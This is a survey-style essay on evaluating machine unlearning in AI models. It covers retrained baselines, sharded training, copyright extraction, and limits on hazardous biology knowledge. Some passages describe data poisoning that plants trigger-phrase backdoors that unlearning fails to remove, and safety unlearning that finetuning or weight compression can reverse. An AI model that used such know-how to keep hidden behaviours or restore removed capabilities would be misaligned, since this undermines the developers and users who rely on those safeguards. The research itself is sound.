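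Even the 2,048-model setup would take 32 million H100-hours with models the size of those in the biology experiment. Triantafillou and colleagues warn that an unlearning method loses its purpose if testing it takes much more compute than retraining. A developer could spread the compute for one thorough test over many later deletions, provided the method works equally well on new data. When the researchers applied the methods to handwritten characters instead of faces, with little retuning, some of the competition's best entries did worse than older methods, and the researchers found no settings that worked for one of them.

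### What the substitutes leave out

Repeating only the last stage of training takes very little compute. One pass over 1.6 million tokens, the amount of retained news in MUSE, takes a 7-billion-parameter model less than three minutes on one H100. Yet Yoon and colleagues point out that several papers using TOFU leave out its retrained model and check only whether the unlearned model still gives the old answers.

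Researchers use the same substitute for models that handle pictures as well as text. *PEBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses 8,000 generated pictures of 200 fictitious people in 40 kinds of scene, and finetunes a baseline only on the pictures to be kept. The pretrained model's training data can't have included these people, but it presumably included photographs of similar scenes. When the task is to forget a scene, the score is 0 if the unlearned model's description matches the true one and 1 if it matches the baseline's. If the baseline can already describe the scene well, 0 and 1 correspond to almost the same description.

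An earlier checkpoint takes no extra training. It is an exact baseline in RESTOR because Rezaei and colleagues added a training stage that contained only the passages to be forgotten, so retraining without them would mean skipping that stage. In ordinary pretraining, the documents to be forgotten may appear anywhere in the run. If n of them are in random positions, the first appears on average after 1/(n + 1) of the run. A checkpoint from just before the first document therefore lacks, on average, about 90% of the training with nine documents and 99.9% with 999.

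Training a model with a tenth of the parameters on a tenth of the tokens takes a hundredth of the operations. *Attribute-to-Delete* argues that a baseline doesn't strictly have to come from the original training procedure, since any useful model that doesn't depend on the forget set is free of its influence. A smaller model trained without the forget set meets that condition, but a large unlearned model could match it only by losing general ability. Results from pairs of small models also don't necessarily carry over to large ones. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, RMU fell further behind filtering as the models grew. Testing several small pairs can reveal such a trend, but extending it to a much larger model is guesswork.

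Other tests replace the baseline with unseen text or pictures of the same kind as the forget set, and check whether the unlearned model treats the unseen data and the forget set alike. Yang and Yeung's screen with unseen probe facts relies on this idea. *Attribute-to-Delete* notes that a classifier that answers at random would pass such a test, because it treats all inputs alike.

The unseen examples may also be easier or harder than the forgotten ones. In the face competition, the original classifier's accuracy on the test photographs was 96.4%, while retrained classifiers' accuracy on the forgotten ones was only 85.6%. A target based on the test photographs would have been about 11 percentage points too high. One possible reason is that the test set included other photographs of people in the training set, whereas the retained data had none of the forgotten people.

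### Predicting the retrained model's outputs

*Attribute-to-Delete* proposes predicting what a retrained model would output, then training the original model to match the prediction. The researchers first tried this with the outputs of real retrained models. They finetuned image classifiers to reproduce these outputs on the forgotten photographs and a sample of the retained ones. The result was close to retraining and took less than 5% of the compute. A new training run needed more than 60% of the full compute to get equally close on the forgotten photographs. (UNDO, which also aims to resist relearning, needed 60 to 80% in the arithmetic experiments.)

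To do without the retrained model, they turned to data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributes to a model's output. For a photograph x, the prediction is

retrained output on x ≈ current output on x − Σ βᵢ(x)

where the sum covers the forgotten examples and βᵢ(x) is the estimated contribution of example i. Suppose a classifier's output for "cat" on some photograph is 4.0, and the three forgotten examples contribute 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1. The predicted output after retraining is 3.0, and the classifier trains towards that number, a target that gradient ascent lacks. The method is called datamodel matching, after the formulas that make the predictions.

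Forgotten examples affect one another as well as themselves. Ignoring these mutual effects still gave good predictions when the forget set was a random sample, but it made predictions clearly worse when the forgotten examples resembled each other, as they would in most real requests.

Estimating the contributions takes the most compute. The researchers trained between 1,000 and 40,000 models on random subsets of the data, recorded their outputs and fitted the β values by regression. They don't count this toward the method's compute because the same estimates serve for many deletion requests. If each of these models took as much compute as a full retraining and each request saved 95% of a retraining, training even 1,000 models would save compute overall only after more than 1,050 requests. A faster estimator, TRAK, needed a thousandth of the compute. Its predictions were less accurate, but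 the resulting classifiers were still closer to retrained ones than those from earlier unlearning methods.

The tests covered only classifiers with 10 or 17 classes. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and *Attribute-to-Delete* acknowledges that estimating each one separately would take too much compute. Predicted outputs also can't replace a baseline in comparisons that require further training or examining activations, because they are only a list of numbers. A model trained to match them may still contain what it was supposed to lose, as Lee and colleagues found when their student model copied a never-trained model's outputs and then quickly relearned Korean.

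### Models designed for deletion

A developer who expects deletion requests can organize training so that exact retraining takes less compute. The model after deletion is then a retrained model itself and needs no separate baseline. The best-known design is SISA, introduced in *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019). It splits the data randomly into shards and trains a separate model on each, so a deletion requires retraining only one model. Each shard is divided into slices that are added to training one after another. The developer saves the model before adding each slice, so retraining can start from the last version that hadn't seen the deleted record.

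If S is the number of shards and K requests arrive together, the developer has to retrain on average on about this share of the data:

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

With 20 shards, one request affects 5% of the data, 20 requests affect 64%, and 60 requests affect 95%. The benefit of sharding is therefore almost gone once there are three requests per shard. Slicing can speed up retraining by a further factor of 1.5 at most for a single request. The results with 20 shards of 50 slices each were:

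| Data | Requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
| Pictures of house numbers | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
| ImageNet photographs | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

The ImageNet figure counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's top five predictions. Accuracy fell so far because each model trained on only a twentieth of the photographs and so had few examples of each of the 1,000 classes. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the drop by starting every model from one already trained on public photographs. With ten shards and a different set of 100 classes, accuracy fell by less than 1 point on the same measure, and by about 4 points when only the top prediction counted. But the guarantee then doesn't cover the public photographs, since deleting one would require retraining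 the shared starting model and everything built on it.

SISA suits occasional requests to delete single records. As Triantafillou and colleagues note, deleting a forget set spread over all the shards takes as much compute as ordinary retraining, and a subject such as virology would appear in every shard. SISA's guarantee also assumes that people don't base their requests on what they see in the published models. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows how to extend the guarantee to such requests by choosing the shards independently of one another.

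FlexOlmo separates data by source instead of at random, so a developer can remove a whole collection at once. Shi and colleagues begin with a model trained only on public text. Each data owner then copies some of its layers to make an "expert" and trains the copy on private data, while the public model stays fixed. The finished model combines the experts, and a router selects a few for each token. Deleting an expert and its entry in the router removes that owner's data without retraining.

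A version with experts for public text, maths, educational text and code averaged 47.8 on 24 tasks. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 51.5, but used twice the training compute. With equal compute and half the data, it scored 46.3. Keeping the sources separate therefore lowered the score by 3.7 points when the data was the same, but did not lower it when the compute was the same. It also makes the model take more compute to run, since the version with eight experts uses 20 billion parameters for each token, nearly three times as many as the public model.

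The average score of 47.8 was measured after a final adjustment of the router on public text chosen to resemble each owner's data. All the experts are present during this step, so it could leave a faint trace of an owner's data in the router even after that owner's expert is removed. Without the adjustment, the average was 46.7, and the parts that remain after a removal have no connection to the deleted data.

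A model can still know about a subject after the expert for it is removed. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. But the public model scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full model with all eight experts. A classifier had removed news articles from the public text, but any it missed were used to train the model that every owner shares. A never-trained baseline can also score above zero on memorization. A model that had never trained on the maths collection reproduced 0.1% of its documents almost exactly when given their opening words, compared with 0.7% for FlexOlmo with its maths expert.

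### Sharing a baseline

Researchers can also share baselines. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models, along with the code and training data, and suggest them as a test bed for unlearning methods. One unfiltered and one filtered model took about 31,000 H100-hours in total. If 50 studies use the pair, that comes to about 600 H100-hours per study.

All these studies then depend on the same topic, recipe and training run, so an accident of that run could affect them all. Since the data is public, another group could train a new copy with a different seed in about 15,600 H100-hours. A company with a proprietary model can use public twins to compare unlearning methods before choosing one, but it still needs a baseline built with its own data and recipe to measure how close its model has come to never having seen the data.

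## Arguments about whether matching the baseline is the right test

A company needs a never-trained model as a baseline only if it wants its own model to behave as if it had never seen the data. Some researchers think only this goal should be called unlearning. Others point out that a publisher and a biosecurity official want different things from a model, and that a never-trained model might satisfy neither.

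### Should "unlearning" mean only retrain equivalence?

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for requests that specify a set of training examples. Their test of success is retrain equivalence.

A request such as "forget Stephen King" doesn't qualify. It could cover King's life, the novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. If a model is to forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. Information about the training data can't settle such questions, so someone has to choose a policy, and the test is whether the model follows it. Yoon and colleagues would call this work suppression, editing or alignment, depending on what it does. On their view, gradient ascent and NPO suppress outputs, RMU makes a model unreliable on a topic, and WMDP measures the suppression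 of a capability.

One objection to the baseline is that nobody can retrain a very large model just to check an unlearning method. Supporters of the baseline answer that a goal stays the same however hard it is to reach. Researchers can use a substitute baseline or claim only that the model no longer reveals the material. This is a good rule for labelling results, but it doesn't help a developer who has to act on a deletion request. Yu and colleagues proved that long runs of gradient ascent can't always reach the retrained model, and Radić and colleagues showed that the trained model and the forget set may not contain enough information to identify it.

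Another objection is that it's enough for a model not to answer. *SoK* (2025), a survey, describes suppression as more pragmatic than true removal, which often requires changing every weight and may make the model less useful. Yoon and colleagues agree that suppression is often sufficient when the only aim is to control outputs. But they are concerned about derived capabilities, their term for skills or habits that a model learns from the forget set and applies beyond its examples. For example, a few poisoned examples can teach a model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. Training the model not to repeat those examples wouldn't remove the behaviour. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing methods often failed to remove such behaviour, even when the forget set contained only poisoned examples.

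Critics also say that the retrained model may be the wrong target. It may invent an answer because it lacks the deleted evidence, or answer correctly because it learned the fact from another document. Yoon and colleagues accept both points but reply that unlearning was never meant to guarantee that a model answers accurately or withholds an answer. That is a sound defense of the definition, but retrain equivalence still shows only that certain data no longer affects a model, and anyone using the test has to decide whether that is what they need.

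The dispute over the word "unlearning" is fairly small. Yoon and colleagues would accept "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" as separate labels, as long as researchers test each claim against the right standard.

### Removing examples or removing a subject

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, by Triantafillou and colleagues, uses "untraining" for removing the effect of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. Each has its own never-trained baseline. Let F be the forget set and G the set of all training examples of the concept, so that F is part of G. Untraining aims at A(D∖F), and unlearning in this sense aims at A(D∖G). The two baselines are the same only if F contains all of G.

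Suppose the training data includes 1,000 virology papers and the forget set contains 50 of them. A model retrained without the 50 still learns from the other 950 and probably answers virology questions about as well as the original model. A model retrained without all 1,000 does much worse. An unlearning method that hardly changes the original model could therefore match the first retrained model but leave in most of the virology ability that the second lacks.

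How far untraining should change a model depends partly on how strongly the model memorized the examples. For an example x with label y, the memorization score is

mem(x) = Pr[a model trained with x predicts y] − Pr[a model trained without x predicts y]

For the photograph of a cat labelled "chair", the two probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.01, giving a score of 0.94. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, they might be 0.99 and 0.98, giving 0.01. If the examples in the forget set all have scores near zero and hardly affect predictions on other examples, the correct way to untrain them is to leave the model unchanged.

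A model trained with differential privacy meets the (ε, δ) definition of unlearning for one deleted record by design, without being changed. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including a record makes no outcome more than about 1.1 times as likely. For k records the limit weakens to kε, so for 50 papers it is 5, which allows some outcomes to be about 148 times as likely. Removing knowledge of virology from the same model would require a large change.

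The choice between the two goals also determines which tests make sense. An attack might fail to detect that the 50 papers were in the training data, which is good evidence of untraining, even though the model can still answer virology questions. Triantafillou and colleagues also discuss a finding that NPO can stop a model from giving a forbidden answer while leaving paraphrases of it likely. This is a failure if the goal was to remove the fact, but if the goal was to remove one document, it is a problem only if a retrained model wouldn't produce the paraphrases.

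The two position papers disagree about hazardous knowledge. Yoon and colleagues exclude it from unlearning because the request doesn't specify a set of training examples, whereas Triantafillou and colleagues treat it as a typical case for unlearning. On the second view, topic-filtered models are attempts to build A(D∖G). This view assumes that G exists and that someone can find it, but Triantafillou and colleagues admit that a sample doesn't determine the concept behind it. Fifty virology papers could equally represent virology, biology or academic writing. Triantafillou and colleagues also exclude general abilities, such as detecting edges in pictures, because a model can learn these from so many different examples that there is no natural set to remove.

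### Removing data does not control outputs

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that the boundaries of G are often arbitrary. To build a model that never saw Spiderman, a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of the character, but photographs of people in Spiderman costumes would remain. Removing everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would probably work, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody objected to. Each choice produces a different baseline, so the same unlearning method may pass with one and fail with another.

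Requests can also be too broad when their forget sets include text the model never saw. *Confess What You Know* (2026) finds that unlearning this text contributes little to forgetting the rest and causes most of the damage to what the model should keep. Retraining avoids this problem because removing a document that was never in the training data changes nothing.

Even if the boundary is clear, a never-trained model may produce what its developer removed from the training data. A model that has seen many telephone numbers can generate one that was deleted. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because its training data included personal photographs, for example from visits to Disney World. A model might also infer someone's health problems from details in a prompt and what it learned about similar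 people.

Bogen and colleagues conclude that removing data and suppressing outputs are separate goals, and that achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. They suspect that people who ask for unlearning often care mainly about outputs. Yoon and colleagues wouldn't dispute the examples, since they think a correctly unlearned model should still use the data it is allowed to keep. The remaining dispute is about the purpose of a request, which varies from case to case.

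### A person's records that also appear elsewhere

Suppose a newspaper article and a public register both describe a doctor's disciplinary hearing, and the doctor asks a developer to delete the article from a model. A model retrained without the article would lack the article's wording and any details found only there, but it would still contain the information in the register.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DUSK*, tested this situation with 120 invented professors. They wrote five documents in different styles, such as an interview and a feature story. Sixty professors appear in all five, and each document also has 12 professors of its own. The researchers finetuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on all five documents, then tried nine ways of unlearning one of them. The scores measure how much the models' answers overlap with the correct ones:

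| Model | Facts only in the deleted document | Facts also in the others | Facts only in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 |

TAU combines gradient ascent with subtracting the weight change that finetuning on the text to be forgotten produces. All nine methods removed too little of what was only in the deleted document and too much of what was also in the other documents. Some of this damage comes from the experiment's design, which ran each method until its score in the last column fell below 70. But most methods removed a larger fraction of the shared facts than of the facts found only in the other documents.

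An evaluator without the retrained model could easily get the ranking backwards. If a test covered all 72 professors in the deleted document equally and treated lower scores as better, the retrained model would score about 83 and TAU about 33, so TAU would look much better than the correct result. TOFU poses a similar problem. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that TOFU's retrained model still gives many answers containing the supposedly forgotten facts.

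If the doctor's complaint is that the developer used the article without permission, unlearning succeeds when the model matches the baseline. Forgetting more would be an error, because the model would lose facts it could properly have learned from the register. Unusual gaps in its answers could also reveal that the article had been in the training data.

But perhaps the doctor wants nobody to learn about the hearing from the model. Retraining wouldn't achieve that, so the developer would have to suppress the facts whatever their source. Bogen and colleagues describe a European precedent for this kind of remedy. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain links from people in the EU who searched for someone's name, but didn't require it to delete the underlying data.

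### A copyrighted novel

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes how much copying varies between books within one model. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce essentially the whole first Harry Potter book from a short prompt taken from its text. Given 50 tokens from anywhere in the book, it reproduces the next 50 verbatim more than 95% of the time. Tens of thousands of attempts failed to extract any significant part of the novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in some models' training data.

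No one retrained Llama without these books, but text the models never saw can substitute for that baseline. Researchers measured how likely models were to produce passages from closely matched unseen books, such as sequels published after the models were trained. The probabilities ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻¹⁶. A passage that a model produces once in 10,000 attempts is at least a trillion times as likely as those passages, so the model must have memorized it.

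A model that is far from the never-trained baseline may still not contain a copy of a work in the legal sense. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy inside a model only if the work is easy to extract. They tentatively conclude that a passage that takes thousands of attempts to extract probably wouldn't count, though better extraction techniques could change the verdict for a particular book. Courts elsewhere have disagreed about whether models contain copies. In 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures in that case.

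Conversely, as the CommonCanvas example suggests, a model that never saw the original may learn its protected features from other people's copies. Bogen and colleagues warn defendants against arguing that a model retrained without the plaintiff's work would have produced the same output, because the retained data may include other copies or adaptations of the work. A plaintiff who shows that the retrained model's output is different also has a problem, because two models trained on identical data can produce different outputs.

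Vyas, Kakade and Barak tried to turn the baseline into a mathematical guarantee in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). Their condition, near access-freeness, compares a model with a "safe" model trained without a given work:

Pr[model's answer resembles the work] ≤ 2^k × Pr[safe model's answer resembles the work]

The condition must hold for every prompt, and a smaller k means stronger protection. If the safe model would reproduce a passage with probability 10⁻¹⁶ and k is 10, the model can reproduce it with probability at most about 10⁻¹³.

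*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can satisfy this condition and still let users copy its training data word for word. One reason is that the condition limits each answer separately, so in Cohen's construction every answer can leak k bits of the training data. A 2,000-character page at 8 bits per character is 16,000 bits, so with k = 10 a user could recover it in 1,600 prompts. In another construction, the main algorithm for achieving the condition returns a model that recites a work when a user describes only its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

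Cohen also reports a legal objection from Katherine Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann. Someone who copied from the plaintiff can't escape liability by showing they would have copied the work from somewhere else.

Cohen's alternative keeps the never-trained baseline but also takes account of the user. It compares the real model with a hypothetical clean room, where the same user works with a model trained without the novel or anything derived from it. Any user whose chance of copying the novel in the clean room is small (at most β) must also have a small chance of copying it with the real model (at most κ). Someone who pastes a chapter into the prompt and asks for a copy would also copy in the clean room, so the guarantee doesn't protect them. Removing everything derived from the novel makes this baseline harder to build than an ordinary retrained model, and again raises the question of where to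 draw the boundary around what to remove.

There is no harm if the model is worse than the baseline at reciting long passages of the novel, because few people have a legitimate need for this. But it is an error if the model can no longer discuss the plot or write a parody, because copyright doesn't protect the plot's basic ideas and a parody may be fair use.

### Hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are never-trained baselines for hazardous biology. An unlearned model that matched them would know little about the topic but could still use relevant facts supplied in the prompt.

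Whether matching the baseline counts as success depends on what a never-trained model can do. Bogen and colleagues observe that someone could work out the formulas of toxic molecules from high-school chemistry. Removing all high-school chemistry to prevent this would go much too far, so a reasonable filter leaves the possibility open. They also consider a user who has a recipe from another source and needs help with one confusing step. A model could give that help without having been trained on the recipe. As models get better at reasoning, they will probably become better able to help with hazards that were not covered in their training data.

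Forgetting more than the baseline can therefore be welcome here, since nobody loses a right if a public model is worse at making pathogens than a never-trained model would be. The circuit-broken models were safer because, unlike never-trained models, they couldn't use a passage in the prompt. DETER models also went beyond the baseline, taking longer to retrain than filtered ones.

Unlearning that goes too far harms legitimate users. A vaccine researcher may ask the same question as an attacker, and the forgetting can spread to ordinary biology. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) adds that someone could use a very robust removal method to suppress legitimate information. Comparing a model with the never-trained baseline doesn't show how much of this harm to accept.

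### Reasoning traces used without permission

Yoon and colleagues give the clearest case for matching the baseline. A developer trains a model on step-by-step maths solutions written by another company's model, although that company's terms prohibit this. The company later demands that the developer remove the solutions' effect.

Suppose training on the solutions raised the model's accuracy on new maths problems from 60% to 75%. If the developer then trained the model to refuse the original problems, it would pass any test based on them but still solve 75% of new ones. A model retrained without the solutions would solve 60%. Retrain equivalence therefore requires the developer to remove the gain of 15 percentage points, even though it is useful and the model does not recite any of the solutions. Yoon and colleagues call this implication uncomfortable but consistent with the purpose of such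 a request.

Most unlearning benchmarks would treat the loss of maths ability as damage, but here a method would fail if it kept that ability. The usual scores for general usefulness also need a baseline, because a high score can mean either that the method protected legitimate skills or that it removed nothing.

The right amount of forgetting also depends on the rest of the training data. If the developer had a licensed collection of solutions that would have brought accuracy to 72% without the disputed ones, retraining would remove only three points. Nobody can work this out from the disputed solutions alone. Falling below the baseline is also an error, since a model that ended up at 50% would have lost skill the developer obtained legitimately. Regulators can order a company to delete a whole model, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement, but that goes beyond undoing the effect of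 the data.

Accuracy of 60% on new problems still wouldn't prove that the borrowed skill was gone. A model can match a never-trained model's outputs and still relearn the skill faster, as Lee and colleagues' student model did with Korean, so an evaluator would also need to test how quickly the model relearns it.

### A fixed limit for hazards

For dangerous knowledge, a developer could ignore the baseline and set a limit on what anyone can make the model do. *BLUR* (2025) uses a simple limit: a model that has forgotten a topic should do no better than random guessing on multiple-choice questions about it. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Bogen and colleagues quote, bases the limit on how much the model helps people. It treats the risk as high if a model would let an expert develop a new kind of threat, or would meaningfully improve the help available to someone with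 basic training who wants to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat.

To state such a limit precisely, a developer has to list the attacks that the model should withstand, such as reworded prompts or a certain amount of finetuning. Let H(a) be the model's dangerous ability after attack a, and let L be the highest acceptable level. The requirement is

H(a) ≤ L for every attack a on the list

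Evaluators can check whether a model stays within a fixed limit on its abilities without doing a second pretraining run or deciding which documents belong to the topic. The same limit can apply to unlearned models, filtered models and models that simply refuse. It also covers abilities that a model builds from general skill or from information in the prompt, which would not count against it in a comparison with a never-trained model.

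Random guessing is a doubtful choice for L because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored above chance on multiple-choice biology questions. *BLUR*'s standard would therefore require an unlearned model to score lower than models never trained on the topic. A score far below chance isn't reassuring either. A model that gets only 5% of four-option questions right probably has information about the answers and is avoiding them.

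The larger problem is that a model can score low on ordinary questions whether the information has been removed or only suppressed. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation. Changes to the final part of a model can hide information that earlier layers still carry, as in the image classifiers that Gao and colleagues tested.

Experiments support the concern. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) traced outputs back to individual units in the network and found that existing methods create new units that counteract the target knowledge without erasing it. Further training, even on harmless data, could bring the knowledge back. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing methods for removing hazardous knowledge fail when someone compresses the model's weights to 4 bits each, a routine step for running a model on smaller computers. A user could therefore accidentally undo the unlearning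 in a model that its developer had certified as safe.

A fixed limit is therefore useful only if the list of attacks is realistic. The list should include finetuning and compression if users will have the weights. Even then, passing shows only that the listed attacks failed, and a better attack may appear after the weights are public.

A never-trained baseline can help explain why an unlearned model fails and what might fix it. Suppose the limit is 40% on some test, and an unlearned model reaches 55% after finetuning. If a filtered model reaches only 35% after the same finetuning, leftover knowledge probably accounts for the difference, and better unlearning could solve the problem. If the filtered model also reaches 55%, finetuning alone is enough to exceed the limit. Removing more knowledge wouldn't help much, so the developer would have to make the model harder to train or keep the weights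 private.

A limit like OpenAI's also involves a comparison, though with people. To judge whether a model gives someone meaningfully more help, an evaluator has to know what that person could do without it, for example with a search engine, and this changes as other tools improve. Outsiders also can't check a limit unless it is public, which was METR's main concern about the tests on gpt-oss.

### Choosing a comparison

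*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends different checks for different purposes. For privacy, it prioritizes checking that the deletion worked and was complete, and for safety, that it survives attempts to undo it. The choice of baseline should also depend on the purpose. Yong and colleagues point out that comparing an unlearned model only with the original measures how much the model changed, not whether it changed in the right way, so that comparison isn't enough for any of these purposes.

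| Purpose | Main comparison | Additional test |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a person's records | Model retrained without the records | Attacks that try to detect whether the records were in the training data |
| Stop a model from revealing facts about a person | Fixed limit on disclosure | Reworded questions and inferences from details in the prompt |
| Stop a model from copying a novel | Fixed limit on how easily users can extract passages | Probability of passages from similar unseen books, to detect memorization |
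| Reduce help with biological weapons | Fixed limit on ability after realistic attacks | Filtered model under the same attacks, to explain any failure |
| Remove reasoning traces used without permission | Model retrained without the traces | New problems of the same kind, before and after relearning |
| Remove poisoned data | Model retrained without any of the poisoned examples | How often the trigger still works |

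For poisoned data, the retraining set must exclude every poisoned example, including any the developer hasn't found. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which methods designed to remove specified examples failed badly when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted data. In practice, nobody has a complete list of the poisoned examples, and a model retrained after removing only the known ones may still respond to the trigger.

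Some requests call for two comparisons. The doctor may want the developer both to delete the newspaper article and to stop the model from mentioning the hearing. These demands can conflict, because a filter that blocks the facts has to recognize them. As Bogen and colleagues note, the developer may have to keep a record of the information the doctor wanted deleted.
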